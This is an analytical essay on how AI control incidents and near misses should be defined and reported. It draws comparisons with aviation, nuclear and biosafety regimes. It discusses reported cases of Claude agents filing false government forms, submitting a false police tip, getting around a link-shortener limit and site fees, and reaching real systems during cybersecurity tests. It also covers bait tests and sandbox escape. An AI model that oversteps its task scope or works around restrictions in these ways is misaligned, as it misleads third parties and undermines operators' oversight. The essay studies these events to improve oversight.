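Nobody had told the model to use the live site, and the practice copy marked the scope of its task. The only doubt is whether the actions were significant. The agencies apply that word to the actions themselves and treat effects separately, as one factor in severity, so these actions can be significant even though nothing came of them. Filing a false application with a government is significant even if a clerk later throws it away. The definition does not settle whether this was one control incident, two or 20.

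A rule that covered only surprising events might have excused most of the filings. By August, Anthropic had already published three cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests, so a company that wanted to avoid reporting could have argued that another case of a model reaching the live internet was to be expected.

The false police tip is less straightforward. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was on a Philadelphia police site that collects information on unsolved murders. On 18 July the model filled in the form. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), it wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and left the name and contact fields empty. The tip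 was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached detectives. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them, on 7 October according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*.

Here the operator had sent the model to real pages and told it to perform tasks on them. If nothing in its instructions ruled out submitting forms, it broke only an unwritten rule against giving false information to the police, and the case counts as a control incident only because the definition includes implicit limits. A definition confined to written limits would be worse, because operators who wrote down fewer limits could have fewer control incidents, and careless operators would have the cleanest records. Critics could still object that an operator can deny afterwards that an unwritten limit existed. The agencies partly address this problem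 by advising operators to state the task's scope and restrictions clearly in the agent's instructions, which reduces the need for implicit limits.

The cases involving fees and tokens show a gap in the definition, which covers only limits "imposed by the operator". Cross describes an agent that used a design flaw in a state government's website to obtain public data that normally costs money. The state had imposed that restriction, so the event counts only if we assume that Anthropic implicitly required its agents to respect other people's restrictions. The agencies seem to assume this, since their examples of control incidents include breaking into a third party's system without authorisation. It would be safer to state the assumption in the definition.

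The link shortener case is the reverse. The operator had built a limit into the tool, and Claude got around it. The effects may have been trivial, but a link shortener disguises a page's address, and the agencies recommend confining agents to a list of approved addresses wherever possible. An agent that has learned to disguise addresses could get past a poorly built list, so an operator that dismisses such cases as insignificant would lose an early warning.

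### Misconfigured tests and deliberate access

Anthropic considers all these cases much less severe than some earlier ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

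It is hard to decide whether these were control incidents. The operator had asked the models to hack only simulated targets, but its own mistake had removed the barrier between those targets and real ones. The better reading is that these were control incidents, because the models went outside the "intended task scope", which was still a simulation. One could argue that the models compromised no security measure because none was left, but the agencies' examples include exploiting a weakness or misconfiguration "introduced by human error". The agencies' definition does not depend on what the agent believed. This makes it easier to apply, but it also puts a model that mistook a real company for a simulated one in the same category as a model that knew the difference and went ahead.

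Another case involved no misconfiguration. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice then but no longer is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Internet use was allowed, so only a description of the task could separate permitted actions from forbidden ones. The institute, rather than the model's developer, was the operator whose limits mattered.

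Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its October report to "persistence", its term for Claude working around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. Cross notes that the same trait makes agents useful. A developer that trains for persistence can therefore expect some workarounds but cannot predict which ones.

The company also judges that the October cases had "minimal real-world impact". That is a fair description of the consequences, given the evidence about the visa forms and the police tip. But the Philadelphia police reminded the company that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators". A false tip that gets past the spam filter could waste the time of detectives investigating a murder. Until the agencies produce a common severity scale, each company will grade its own incidents, and the people affected may consider them more severe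 than the company does.

### Reporting whatever undermines a safety case

An earlier proposal would have developers commit in advance to claims that an event could disprove. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) suggests that developers write a national security case before releasing a frontier system. This is a safety case limited to extreme threats, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control of an autonomous system. Developers would then have to report "any event which weakens a claim" in that document.

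At the top level of a case, the developer might claim that its system poses no unacceptable cyber threat. Below that, it would make more concrete claims, such as that the system cannot help a technically skilled person with no cybersecurity training find and exploit flaws in realistic conditions. Evidence would support each of these claims, and might come from an uplift study, in which novices attempt a task with and without the system so that researchers can see whether it improves their results.

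Suppose the developer then discovers someone using the released system to learn how to intercept communications at an electricity substation. That contradicts the claim about non-experts, so the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could coordinate an emergency response. Later it could use its access to the model and the developer's documents to investigate the cause, and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

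Ortega prefers this test to the OECD's wording about events that "could plausibly lead to" harm. If a company's staff learn that someone will use its system to strengthen an attack on a water treatment plant, they may not know what could plausibly follow, particularly without a water systems expert on call. With a national security case, they would have done much of the thinking before releasing the system. Ortega also points out that reports in other dangerous industries often concern precursors to harm. In 2024, for example, a nuclear operator had to notify the NRC because a secondary containment building had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor core was about to melt.

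Ortega acknowledges several of the proposal's gaps. One is that a developer can reduce the number of reportable events by making fewer claims. Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims at the top, including one that the list of risks is complete. If a model then helped with a type of malware that the case never mentions, that would still undermine the claim of completeness. This is a strong answer because such a claim makes every serious surprise reportable, but it works only if the agency has the staff and the authority to reject a thin document.

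A harder problem is that Ortega offers no standard of evidence for "weakens". On one natural reading, an event weakens a claim if it makes the claim less likely to be true. Suppose a developer is 95% confident in a claim, which is odds of 19 to 1. If it then sees an event that would be twice as likely if the claim were false, the odds fall to 9.5 to 1 and its confidence to about 90%. An event 20 times as likely if the claim were false would lower its confidence from 95% to about 49%. Both events weaken the claim, but if the law required reports of both, the agency would receive a notice every time a chatbot gave a slightly worrying answer. If the law required a report only of the second, someone would have to set the threshold, and developers would need probability estimates they do not have. A workable rule might require a report if the developer would not have signed the claim had it known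 of the event beforehand. Applying that rule would still take judgement, but engineers and regulators could at least base their arguments on a document that already exists.

None of Anthropic's October incidents would have been reportable under the proposal as it stands, because they happened in tests and internal use, and Ortega's scheme covers systems already released to the public. The paper notes that developers could also write cases for internal use. If Anthropic had written one claiming that its agents would stay inside their test environments, the visa filings would have directly contradicted that claim. The police tip would have contradicted it much less clearly, because that model had been told to work on live pages. Neither event would have cast much doubt on a claim about biological weapons.

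In retrospect, the EcoHealth condition looks like a national security case with a single claim. NIH accepted the claim that the altered viruses would not become more dangerous, and asked EcoHealth to report one kind of evidence against it. If Jackson's team had written down a similar claim about their mousepox virus before they started, the deaths of the vaccinated mice would have refuted it, and the team would have known they had something to report.

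### Where each field has a baseline

A biologist can usually compare a surprising result with physical controls. The parent virus, the resistant strain of mice and the vaccinated animals can all be studied alongside the altered virus. AI developers have no comparison as good for an agent's conduct. They can compare a model with its predecessor, but the two will differ in many respects at once, and much depends on the task and the access they give it. Mythos 5 exceeded its scope in nine of 43 runs for the British institute. In its first search of its own cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The models, tasks and thresholds for counting all differed, so neither figure is a baseline for judging the next model.

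AI developers have far better records of what happened than biologists do. A transcript preserves an agent's commands step by step, while a laboratory notebook contains what somebody thought worth writing down, and EcoHealth could not obtain the Wuhan institute's notebooks. Anthropic was able to go back to its tests months later, and it found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used an initial scan for signs of internet access to pick out 9.2 million, and had Claude review those. It found no further cases as severe as the four. A review like this depends on knowing what to look for, and the reviewer was a model from the same family as the models being investigated.

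Written permission is a usable baseline in both fields if it is written properly. A protocol sets out what a laboratory may do, and good instructions do the same for an AI agent. But neither field can reliably predict how dangerous a new result would be. A virologist can measure tenfold growth in mice without knowing what it would mean in people, and an AI company can know exactly which form its agent submitted but have no agreed scale for rating how serious that was.

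The fields also differ in how risky it is to check a surprising result. An AI developer can rerun the same task in a sealed environment to see whether an agent's behaviour was a fluke. A virologist who wants to confirm that a virus has become more dangerous has to grow more of it, which the EcoHealth condition was meant to prevent until NIH had seen the data. A rule for biology should therefore require a report at the first credible sign, before anyone repeats the experiment, whereas an AI developer can report and repeat the test on the same day.

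## Near misses and what they show

The false visa applications and the false police tip did almost no harm, like most events that reporting systems in other industries collect. The argument for collecting harmless events in AI came largely from aviation. In 2023 Shrishak, a technology policy researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, proposed that companies that develop and deploy AI systems report their near misses. Reporting would be voluntary, confidential and free of penalties, as it is for pilots. Existing catalogues of AI incidents relied on press reports, and journalists seldom hear about accidents that somebody prevented.

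The argument for such a scheme has four premises:

1. Near misses are far more common than accidents, so they supply evidence before anyone is hurt.
2. They share causes with accidents, so removing the causes of one prevents the other.
3. People will report them.
4. Someone will learn from the reports.

### How common near misses are

The best-known figure on near misses comes from H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In 1931 he estimated that out of 330 workplace accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety trainers still draw the ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

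In *Reviewing Heinrich*, Manuele (2011) looked for the data behind Heinrich's ratio but could not find it. Even the co-author of a later edition of Heinrich's book had only the earlier editions to work from. The fourth edition, published 28 years after the first, mentioned a study of more than 5,000 cases. If the ratio held in that sample, over 4,500 of the cases were accidents that injured nobody, and Manuele doubts that anyone kept files on so many of these accidents. Heinrich also changed his description of the 330 accidents without explanation. In the first edition they all had the same cause, in the second they were "of the same kind", and by the third they had also happened to the same person.

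A single ratio of harmless accidents to injuries cannot fit every hazard. Manuele imagines a builder who steps backwards through an unguarded opening on the tenth floor. Heinrich's figures would give the builder a ten in eleven chance of being unhurt.

Many people also misread the top of the triangle. Heinrich counted any injury reported to an insurer or a state compensation official as "major", and most of these were neither deaths nor fractures. Manuele describes a safety director who thought that one death and 30 injuries that kept people off work had confirmed the ratio, when all 31 belonged in the top category.

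Other sources give different proportions. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide*, a review of accident models, cites a later triangle with 30 near misses for each major injury. A hospital study that Wei and Heim cite found that 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm and under 1% did major harm. Harmless events seem to outnumber serious ones almost everywhere, so the first premise holds. But the proportion varies too much for anyone to calculate how many disasters to expect from an AI company's number of near misses.

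### Whether they share causes with disasters

Tinsley, a management professor at Georgetown University, writes that many, perhaps most, man-made disasters follow near misses. In 1974, for example, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain that another airline's crew had narrowly missed six weeks earlier. But looking back from disasters leaves out the near misses that no disaster followed.

Heinrich also claimed that harmless accidents and major injuries usually have the same main causes. If so, a company that halved its small accidents should roughly halve its large ones. Manuele tests this by comparing US insurance claims for injured workers in 1999 and 2003. Claims fell in every size band that Manuele cites, but larger claims fell less. The fall for claims of $10,000 to $50,000 was about a third of the fall for claims under $2,000, and the fall for claims above $50,000 was about a fifth of it. The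 cost of a claim is a rough measure of severity, but the pattern is what one would expect if small and large accidents often had different causes. Manuele adds that many serious accidents are singular events, with several interacting causes and few precedents in the records.

Some evidence favours Heinrich. *Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018), a study from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, covered more than 25,000 workplaces over 13 years. Those with more minor incidents were more likely to have a death, and the association was weaker for less severe incidents. Whether the results formed a triangle depended on how the researchers divided incidents by severity. They did not test whether minor incidents and deaths had the same causes. A badly run factory may have more cut fingers and a higher risk of an explosion,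 but blade guards would not prevent the explosion.

The second premise therefore holds only for some near misses. The most informative ones could have been disasters if one detail had been different. Manuele accepts that frequent accidents may predict severe ones where a source of high energy is present, such as heavy machinery or live wiring. Helicopters flying close to airliners meet this condition, and according to ThinkReliability's *Near Misses are Crystal Balls*, such close passes happened near Washington for years before the 2025 collision. For an AI agent, the equivalent of energy is access, so a blocked attempt to delete a hospital's records deserves a report even if it happens once, while a thousand misspelt names probably do not.

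### Whether people report them

A change in US aviation policy was close to an experiment on the third premise. From 1968 to 1971, airlines that reported a near miss to the Federal Aviation Administration were immune from punishment for it. McKenzie and Shughart's *Deregulation and Air Travel Safety* gives an average of 1,620 reported near misses a year then. In 1972, when the immunity expired, the number reported fell to 231. The drop was too large and sudden to come from safer flying alone, so airlines were probably reporting a smaller share of their near misses.

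A rising count can be just as misleading. Reported near misses on scheduled domestic flights rose from 231 in 1972 to 840 in 1986, while deaths per billion passenger-miles fell from an average of 1.19 in 1972–78 to 0.48 in 1979–86. Much of the rise came from an increase in flying, but near misses per billion passenger-miles also rose, from about 1.6 to 2.3. A new monitoring system may explain some of the increase in the last two years of that period, and officials told McKenzie and Shughart that the numbers also followed attention from the press and Congress.

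Protection from punishment may not be enough to persuade companies to join a reporting scheme. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of 800 US railway companies joined a confidential scheme modelled on aviation's, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim expect similar reluctance from AI developers, who compete intensely and guard technical details.

Managers' priorities also affect whether people report near misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes a study of problems on uncrewed NASA flights over two decades. People were more likely to report near misses in periods when the agency emphasised safety over other goals. A fall in reports may therefore be a sign of growing danger.

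AI developers have an advantage in detecting near misses because software can record every command that a filter blocks. They can learn of a near miss without anyone admitting a mistake, but the company still has to decide whether to tell anyone else.

### Defences or luck

People can read almost any near miss either as reassuring evidence that the defences worked or as a sign that luck prevented an accident the defences would have allowed.

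Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* gives an example from four airports with equipment to track aircraft on the ground. In one month, no two aircraft collided on a taxiway, but aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision 40 times.

| Airport | Close calls | Aircraft interactions | Close calls per 100,000 interactions |
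|---|---|---|---|
| New York (JFK) | 8 | 148,883 | 5.4 |
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8.3 |
| Minneapolis–St Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30.4 |

The researchers who cited these counts asked whether Atlanta was more dangerous than Minneapolis or just more skilful at moving aircraft close together. The university reports that Atlanta's rate is 31% higher than Minneapolis's, but by these counts it is slightly lower. Memphis has a much higher rate than either, but that rate is based on only five events. Someone would have to examine each close call to determine whether skill or luck kept the aircraft apart, because the counts don't include that information.

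A near miss can be bad news even when the defence clearly worked. Suppose a company expects its AI agents to attempt a forbidden data transfer once a year, and believes that its filter stops 99 attempts in 100, so it expects one leak a century. In January the filter stops 12 attempts. At that pace there will be 144 attempts a year, and a filter that good would still let through one or two of them. The 12 successes also don't prove that the filter is that good, because one that missed 22% of attempts would still stop 12 in a row about one time in 20. The company has learned much more about how often it needs the filter than about how well the filter works.

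### Whether anyone learns

Experiments suggest that people tend to find near misses reassuring. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure, depending on the version they read. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but significantly differently after a failure. Only chance separated the near miss from the failure, so participants were largely judging the outcome.

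In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley gave some participants information about earlier near misses and then asked everyone to choose between a safer and a riskier option. Those with the information were more likely to take the risk. Dillon and Tinsley found that these participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. If they had lowered it, taking the risk could have been reasonable.

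Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports the same effect outside spaceflight, with both risk professionals and members of the public taking fewer precautions against floods and hurricanes after a near miss. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took more risks if they saw the event as a disaster that did not occur, but became more careful if they saw it as one that almost did. A report form could make use of this by including the question "What would have happened if the last defence had failed?"

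Much of this work comes from one small group of researchers, and people may choose differently when their own jobs or lives are at stake. Members of the same group therefore studied what real companies did. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) analysed the records of US commercial airlines from 1990 to 2007 (64 airlines, according to *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016)). They used fixed-effects Poisson regression, a method for counts of rare events that compares each airline with itself at other times, so lasting differences between airlines do not distort the result.

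Airlines' safety improved after accidents, whether their own or other airlines', and after near misses with obvious danger, such as a fire on board or ice on the wings. It did not improve after near misses that looked harmless, such as a faulty cockpit display or poor handling of an aircraft as it slowed down after landing. Madsen told Georgetown University that airlines learned from a near miss if it fell into a recognised category that people knew had caused accidents before.

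Madsen and colleagues regard the other near misses as a wasted opportunity. But those events may have had little to do with accidents, so there was less to learn from them. The regression alone cannot rule this out, but the crash of Southwest Flight 1455 supports the researchers' view in at least one case. In March 2000, its pilots made a steep, fast approach to a short runway in Burbank, California. The plane went through a metal blast fence, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station. Such approaches had worked before, and pilots had come to treat them as normal.

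The fourth premise is therefore the weakest. Few kinds of AI failure have a history of disasters, so if AI developers learn as airlines do, they will overlook many of their most useful near misses. Collecting more reports would not solve this unless someone had the job of looking for danger in events that seem harmless. That person could not study every event. Madsen cites research showing that crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of commercial flights.

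### Control near misses in three cases

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control near miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". The definition covers incidents avoided by luck as well as those prevented by good defences. The agencies advise organisations to be able to stop an AI agent quickly when they detect a near miss. The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents does not cover near misses.

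Three invented cases show how the definition works.

A company asks an agent to tidy a customer database. Without being told to, the agent tries to copy the data to an outside server, and a network filter blocks the transfer. This is at least a near miss, because a gap in the filter would have let the data out. It may be a full control incident if the agent's instructions prohibited outside transfers, because the attempt itself then broke an explicit policy. The agencies do not say whether an unsuccessful attempt "compromises" a policy. The term is more useful if it excludes unsuccessful attempts, because otherwise almost every blocked attempt would be an incident and few near misses would be left.

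An agent working in a sandbox notes in its log that a misconfigured connection leads to the open internet, then finishes its task without using the connection. This is not a control incident, because the agent has compromised nothing. Wei and Heim might call the open connection a situation, since nothing has gone wrong yet. Under the agencies' definition, the event is probably a near miss, because the agent's discovery is an occurrence and the agencies expect agents to exploit misconfigurations frequently. The agent may have respected the limit, or it may have had no use for the internet during the task. Either way, the operator should close the connection and should not treat one such run as proof that the agent is trustworthy.

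**A torn glove with no exposure.** A technician working with a dangerous virus removes the outer of two pairs of gloves and finds a tear. The inner glove is intact, and no virus has reached the skin. The agencies' definition applies only to AI agents, but the same test works here if "exposure" replaces "control incident". If the glove tore while the technician was handling the virus, this was a near miss, and the inner glove served the same purpose as the filter in the first case. If the technician found the tear before opening the sample, a routine check removed the hazard before a near miss could occur. The laboratory might still record the tear, since several in one batch of gloves would point to a manufacturing fault.

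### Tests designed to provoke misbehaviour

Some evaluations tempt an agent to misbehave. A tester might leave a fake administrator password in a file to see whether the agent uses it. Control incidents can happen in tests, and *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) describes the agencies' practices as focusing especially on unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards, which are often the models under test. So an agent that uses the fake password might seem to have caused an incident, and one that opens the file but hesitates might seem to have caused a near miss.

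There are good reasons not to count these events individually. The tester set out to learn whether the agent would take the password, and the test answered that question. A company that ran 10,000 such tests would also have far more near misses than a company that ran none. If regulators treated a high count as a sign of carelessness, companies would have a reason to test less, just as airlines reported less after they lost their immunity.

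A test may be the only chance to see dangerous behaviour before it does damage. An agent that takes a fake password in a test might also take a real one, and excluding all test behaviour from failure reports would hide that risk.

The best way to decide whether a test produced a near miss is to ask which limit was at risk. If the tester told the agent to break out, its attempt was instructed and falls outside the definition. If the tester only tempted it with a fake password, the action was uninstructed, but the password protected nothing. The operator planted it as bait, not to define the task or ensure human oversight. The sandbox around the test is a real limit. If the agent takes the bait and then tries to get out of the sandbox, and only a filter stops it, the operator has had a near miss and should treat it like any other.

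Results involving bait are more useful as rates. If one version of an agent takes the password in four of 1,000 runs and the next in 37, the comparison is far more informative than 41 separate reports. The number of attempts is also known, unlike in most near-miss records. A single result could still matter if it contradicted a claim in a safety case of the kind Ortega proposes, such as that the agent never uses passwords it was not given.

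Configuration errors need to be reported differently because one error can cause many near misses. When Anthropic's cybersecurity tests were connected to the open internet by mistake, the danger was present even in runs where the model attacked only its simulated targets, so each of those runs could count as a near miss. One report that described the error and gave the number of runs would be more useful than a separate report for each.

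## Which events should trigger a report

An aviation agency that asked for a report of every potentially hazardous error would receive reports on most commercial flights. A reporting rule therefore needs a trigger, the condition that obliges someone to file a report. Existing triggers rely on harm, lists of events, failed barriers, severity scores, baselines, judgement or rates, and many systems combine several.

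### Harm and lists of events

Harm is the easiest trigger to apply, because people usually notice it and lawyers can define it exactly. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* counts an injury as serious if, for example, it puts someone in hospital for more than 48 hours or breaks any bone, apart from simple fractures of the fingers, toes or nose. But a report of harm comes too late to protect the victim, and it may not come at all if the person who sees the dangerous event cannot see the result. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, give the example of a developer that sees its model helping someone with a weapon. Any attack would happen outside the developer's systems, and the developer might never learn that its model was connected to it.

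The US aviation rules therefore add a closed list of incidents that operators must report immediately even if nobody is hurt. It includes fires in flight, failures of the flight controls and airliners landing on the wrong runway. An operator can check an event against the list in minutes, but the people who wrote it could not include failures they had never seen. In 2010 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, had to extend the list, partly because the electronic screens in newer cockpits sometimes went blank.

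The board's first draft could have required a report when a single electronic temperature gauge failed (Federal Register, 2010). The final version names the types of screen it covers and requires a report only if more than half of those screens lose all their information. The board excluded flickering, although it agreed with a commenter that flickering can be a symptom of an underlying fault.

Five commenters feared that another addition, on automatic collision warnings, would produce an unmanageable number of reports. The board narrowed it to cover mainly warnings that a crew must obey to avoid a substantial risk of collision. It also replied that a large number of such events would itself be a major safety issue. This is a good reason not to narrow a trigger just because it may produce many reports, but someone would still have to read them.

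Australia's list of reportable events depends on the type of flight. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Aviation reporting requirements* explains that people must telephone about the most serious events as soon as they reasonably can and report others in writing within 72 hours. If a landing is hard enough to exceed the aircraft's limits but does no damage, only passenger flights require a written report, not cargo flights. The bureau reasons that reports about passenger flights do more for public safety. But it also loses evidence from cargo aircraft that may be the same model as the passenger aircraft.

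Gomez and colleagues propose a short list of AI incidents, modelled on the list of diseases that governments must always report to the WHO. It covers AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), and a developer's loss of control. Their framework is meant for deciding which incidents need international coordination, so its threshold is higher than that for an ordinary report to a national agency. They would act before harm is confirmed if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is otherwise likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the result.

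### Failed barriers and severity scores

Nuclear regulators want reports of failed safety defences whether or not a hazard got through. According to the eCFR, the main events that US plant operators must report by telephone fall into three groups.

| Deadline | Events |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | A declared emergency; an authorised departure from the plant's technical specifications |
| 4 hours | A shutdown that the technical specifications require; emergency cooling that starts, or should have started, in response to a real signal; a planned news release about health or safety |
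| 8 hours | A seriously degraded safety barrier; an unanalysed condition; a fault that could have stopped a safety system from working; a major loss of emergency communications |

The news release is on the list because the NRC may need these calls to get accurate information for responding to public concern, as well as to take immediate action.

The words "should have started" are important because, without them, operators would not have to report an emergency cooling system that failed to start when the reactor needed it. Operators need not report two kinds of harmless event: emergency cooling that starts as part of a planned test, and the failure of a single component if a working backup in the same system could do the job.

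An AI company could apply the same trigger to barriers such as its sandboxes, network filters and monitoring software. But a company that lets its agents use the internet without a filter would never have to report a filter failure, so a regulator would also have to specify which barriers a company needs.

Severity scores let people compare very different events. The best-known example is the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which runs from 0 to 7. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents, levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. The International Atomic Energy Agency asks governments to inform it of events at level 2 or above.

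Scoring an event requires information that may not exist in the first hours. Japanese regulators first rated the 2011 Fukushima accident at level 4, then raised it to 5, and did not raise it to 7 until a month after the accident began. Level 4 was still high enough to prompt a report, but an early underestimate could keep a less obvious event below the threshold.

A score also needs categories that fit the harm. Gomez and colleagues applied a five-level scale to two AI cases. In one, users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent. In the other, chatbot users suffered psychological harm. Both cases reached level 3 in several categories by the scale's numerical descriptions, but neither reached level 4, the threshold for escalation, in any category. The scale had no way to combine categories, yet the paper counts both cases as escalated, so the assessors must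 have relied partly on the judgement that the score was supposed to replace.

### Baselines, judgement and rates

A rule that requires reports of anything outside a baseline, such as a drug's list of known side effects, can cover failures that nobody thought to name, but it misses disasters that somebody predicted. A clause that relies on judgement can cover both. Australia's list of aviation incidents is "not exhaustive", and people must also report any other event on a passenger flight that "affects, or could affect" safety. The ATSB interprets this to mean an event that could endanger the aircraft or its occupants if nobody corrected it. The duty applies even if the crew did correct it.

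Deciding whether to report an event takes time. In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, petitioned the NRC to stop requiring immediate notification of non-emergency events. NRC's *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021) summarises the public comments on the petition. One commenter complained that words such as "seriously", "significantly" and "could" led to strenuous debates within companies and with the regulator. Another estimated that each operator carried out 30 to 40 evaluations a year that ended in no report. Industry commenters had an interest in stressing the burden because they wanted fewer duties, but the NRC agreed that the effort of deciding whether to report varies widely. For example, an operator knows at once whether it is issuing a press release, but it may need engineers to recognise an unanalysed condition.

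People also judge badly when they have grown used to a danger, as pilots had with steep, fast approaches before the Burbank crash. A specific list of events works better in such cases. The Australian list includes unstable approaches that the crew continues. Unless the airline has its own criteria, an approach is unstable if, for example, the aircraft is descending at more than 1,000 feet a minute when close to the ground. Pilots have to report such an approach even if they consider it normal.

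A rate trigger suits failures that matter only in large numbers. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft monitor that raises a high-severity alert if more than 4% of one service's calls to other services fail over 60 minutes. If a service made 10 million calls in that hour, 390,000 could fail without an alert. This may be tolerable if the failures are slow replies, but not if one of them deletes a hospital's records. Thresholds based on totals can reduce the problem. According to Gomez and colleagues, the European Union's rules for financial companies use several measures, including whether a computer failure affects more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients and whether it lasts more than 24 hours.

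### The cost of a wider trigger

Suppose AI developers record 2,000 anomalies a year, 10 of which reveal a serious flaw, and each report takes 20 hours to prepare and assess. A regulator is choosing between three triggers.

| Trigger | Reports | Serious flaws found | Hours | Reports that reveal a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: confirmed serious harm | 5 | 2 | 100 | 40% |
| B: harm, failed barriers and a short list | 200 | 8 | 4,000 | 4% |
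| C: every anomaly | 2,000 | 10 | 40,000 | 0.5% |

Moving from trigger A to B takes 3,900 more hours and uncovers six more flaws, or 650 hours for each extra flaw. Moving from B to C takes another 36,000 hours and uncovers two more, or 18,000 hours each. This jump isn't visible in trigger C's average of 4,000 hours per flaw, which spreads the extra hours over all ten flaws.

Whether 18,000 hours, about a year's work for ten people, is too much depends on what the last two flaws could do. The work would be worthwhile if they could let an agent shut down a hospital's network, but not if they only garbled invoices. The anomalies that B leaves out are also likely to resemble the harmless-looking near misses that airlines failed to learn from.

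NRC's *Agency information collection activities* estimates that an earlier cut in nuclear reporting would save 270 hours a year through 180 fewer telephone notifications (1.5 hours each) and 13,500 hours a year through 270 fewer written reports (50 hours each). Operators would have to spend about 20,800 hours revising procedures and retraining staff, equal to roughly a year and a half of the savings.

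A regulator could require a short notice of every anomaly and request full reports on only some of them. If developers spent 1.5 hours on a notice for each of the 2,000 anomalies, and the regulator asked for a full report on the 200 most worrying, the total would be 7,000 hours. If the regulator chose well enough to find all 10 flaws, the last two would take 1,500 hours each to find instead of 18,000. But if it picked the same 200 anomalies as trigger B, the additional 3,000 hours spent on notices would reveal no more flaws. US aviation already has a similar system, in which operators must notify the NTSB of a listed incident immediately but file a full report only if the board asks for one.

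The table also omits the time that companies spend deciding not to report. If staff needed five hours per anomaly to establish that trigger B did not cover the other 1,800, they would spend 9,000 hours, more than twice as long as the reports themselves take. Trigger C needs no such decisions, so the table overstates how much more time it takes than trigger B. A narrow trigger with vague wording can take more time than a broader one that staff can apply at a glance.

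The example also assumes that readers spot every flaw in the reports they receive. Under trigger C, 1,990 of the 2,000 reports reveal nothing serious, and a reader who has grown used to that may skim the other 10. Sidhu and colleagues raise the same concern about automatic alerts, which people have to check.

In practice the regulator would not know that there were 10 flaws. It could audit a random sample of the anomalies that B leaves unreported, but a sample of 100 would have only about an 11% chance of including at least one of the two remaining flaws. An audit that finds no flaws is therefore weak evidence that the trigger is wide enough.

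### Events that nobody notices

A trigger has no effect if nobody notices the event. Gomez and colleagues describe three layers that depend on one another. The data layer covers what can be detected and who can detect it. The definitions layer covers what counts as an incident and how to measure harm. The trigger layer contains the thresholds and rules. A gap in either of the first two layers can make the trigger useless.

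Suppose a law requires a report if a chatbot seriously harms a user's mental health. The company has the user's conversations and the user's doctor has the medical record, but neither has both. Even if they could combine the two, they might have no agreed definition of emotional dependence or of how severe it must be to require a report. Shortening the deadline or lowering the threshold would not solve these problems.

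Gomez and colleagues tested their framework on ten real incidents. The framework is a series of questions, beginning with whether AI was a causal factor. Five incidents led to escalation, two to a lesser alert, and three were discarded. One of the discarded cases was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. This shows the danger of starting with the cause, because people often don't learn it until late. In the hypothetical pneumonia outbreak, by contrast, the unknown cause was a reason to notify the WHO.

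The test shows how a trigger works on ten incidents that were already on record, but it cannot show how many events go unnoticed. The framework's designers judged the results themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide some cases differently.

Chen and colleagues provide better evidence about detection. They studied Microsoft's records of incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 in its generative AI cloud services, which run models that produce text and images. People (engineers and customers, for example) reported 38.3% of the incidents, and automatic monitors detected the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%. One reason for the difference was that nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. Another was that engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service, and a monitor that counts failed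 calls, for instance, will not detect a fluent answer that is wrong.

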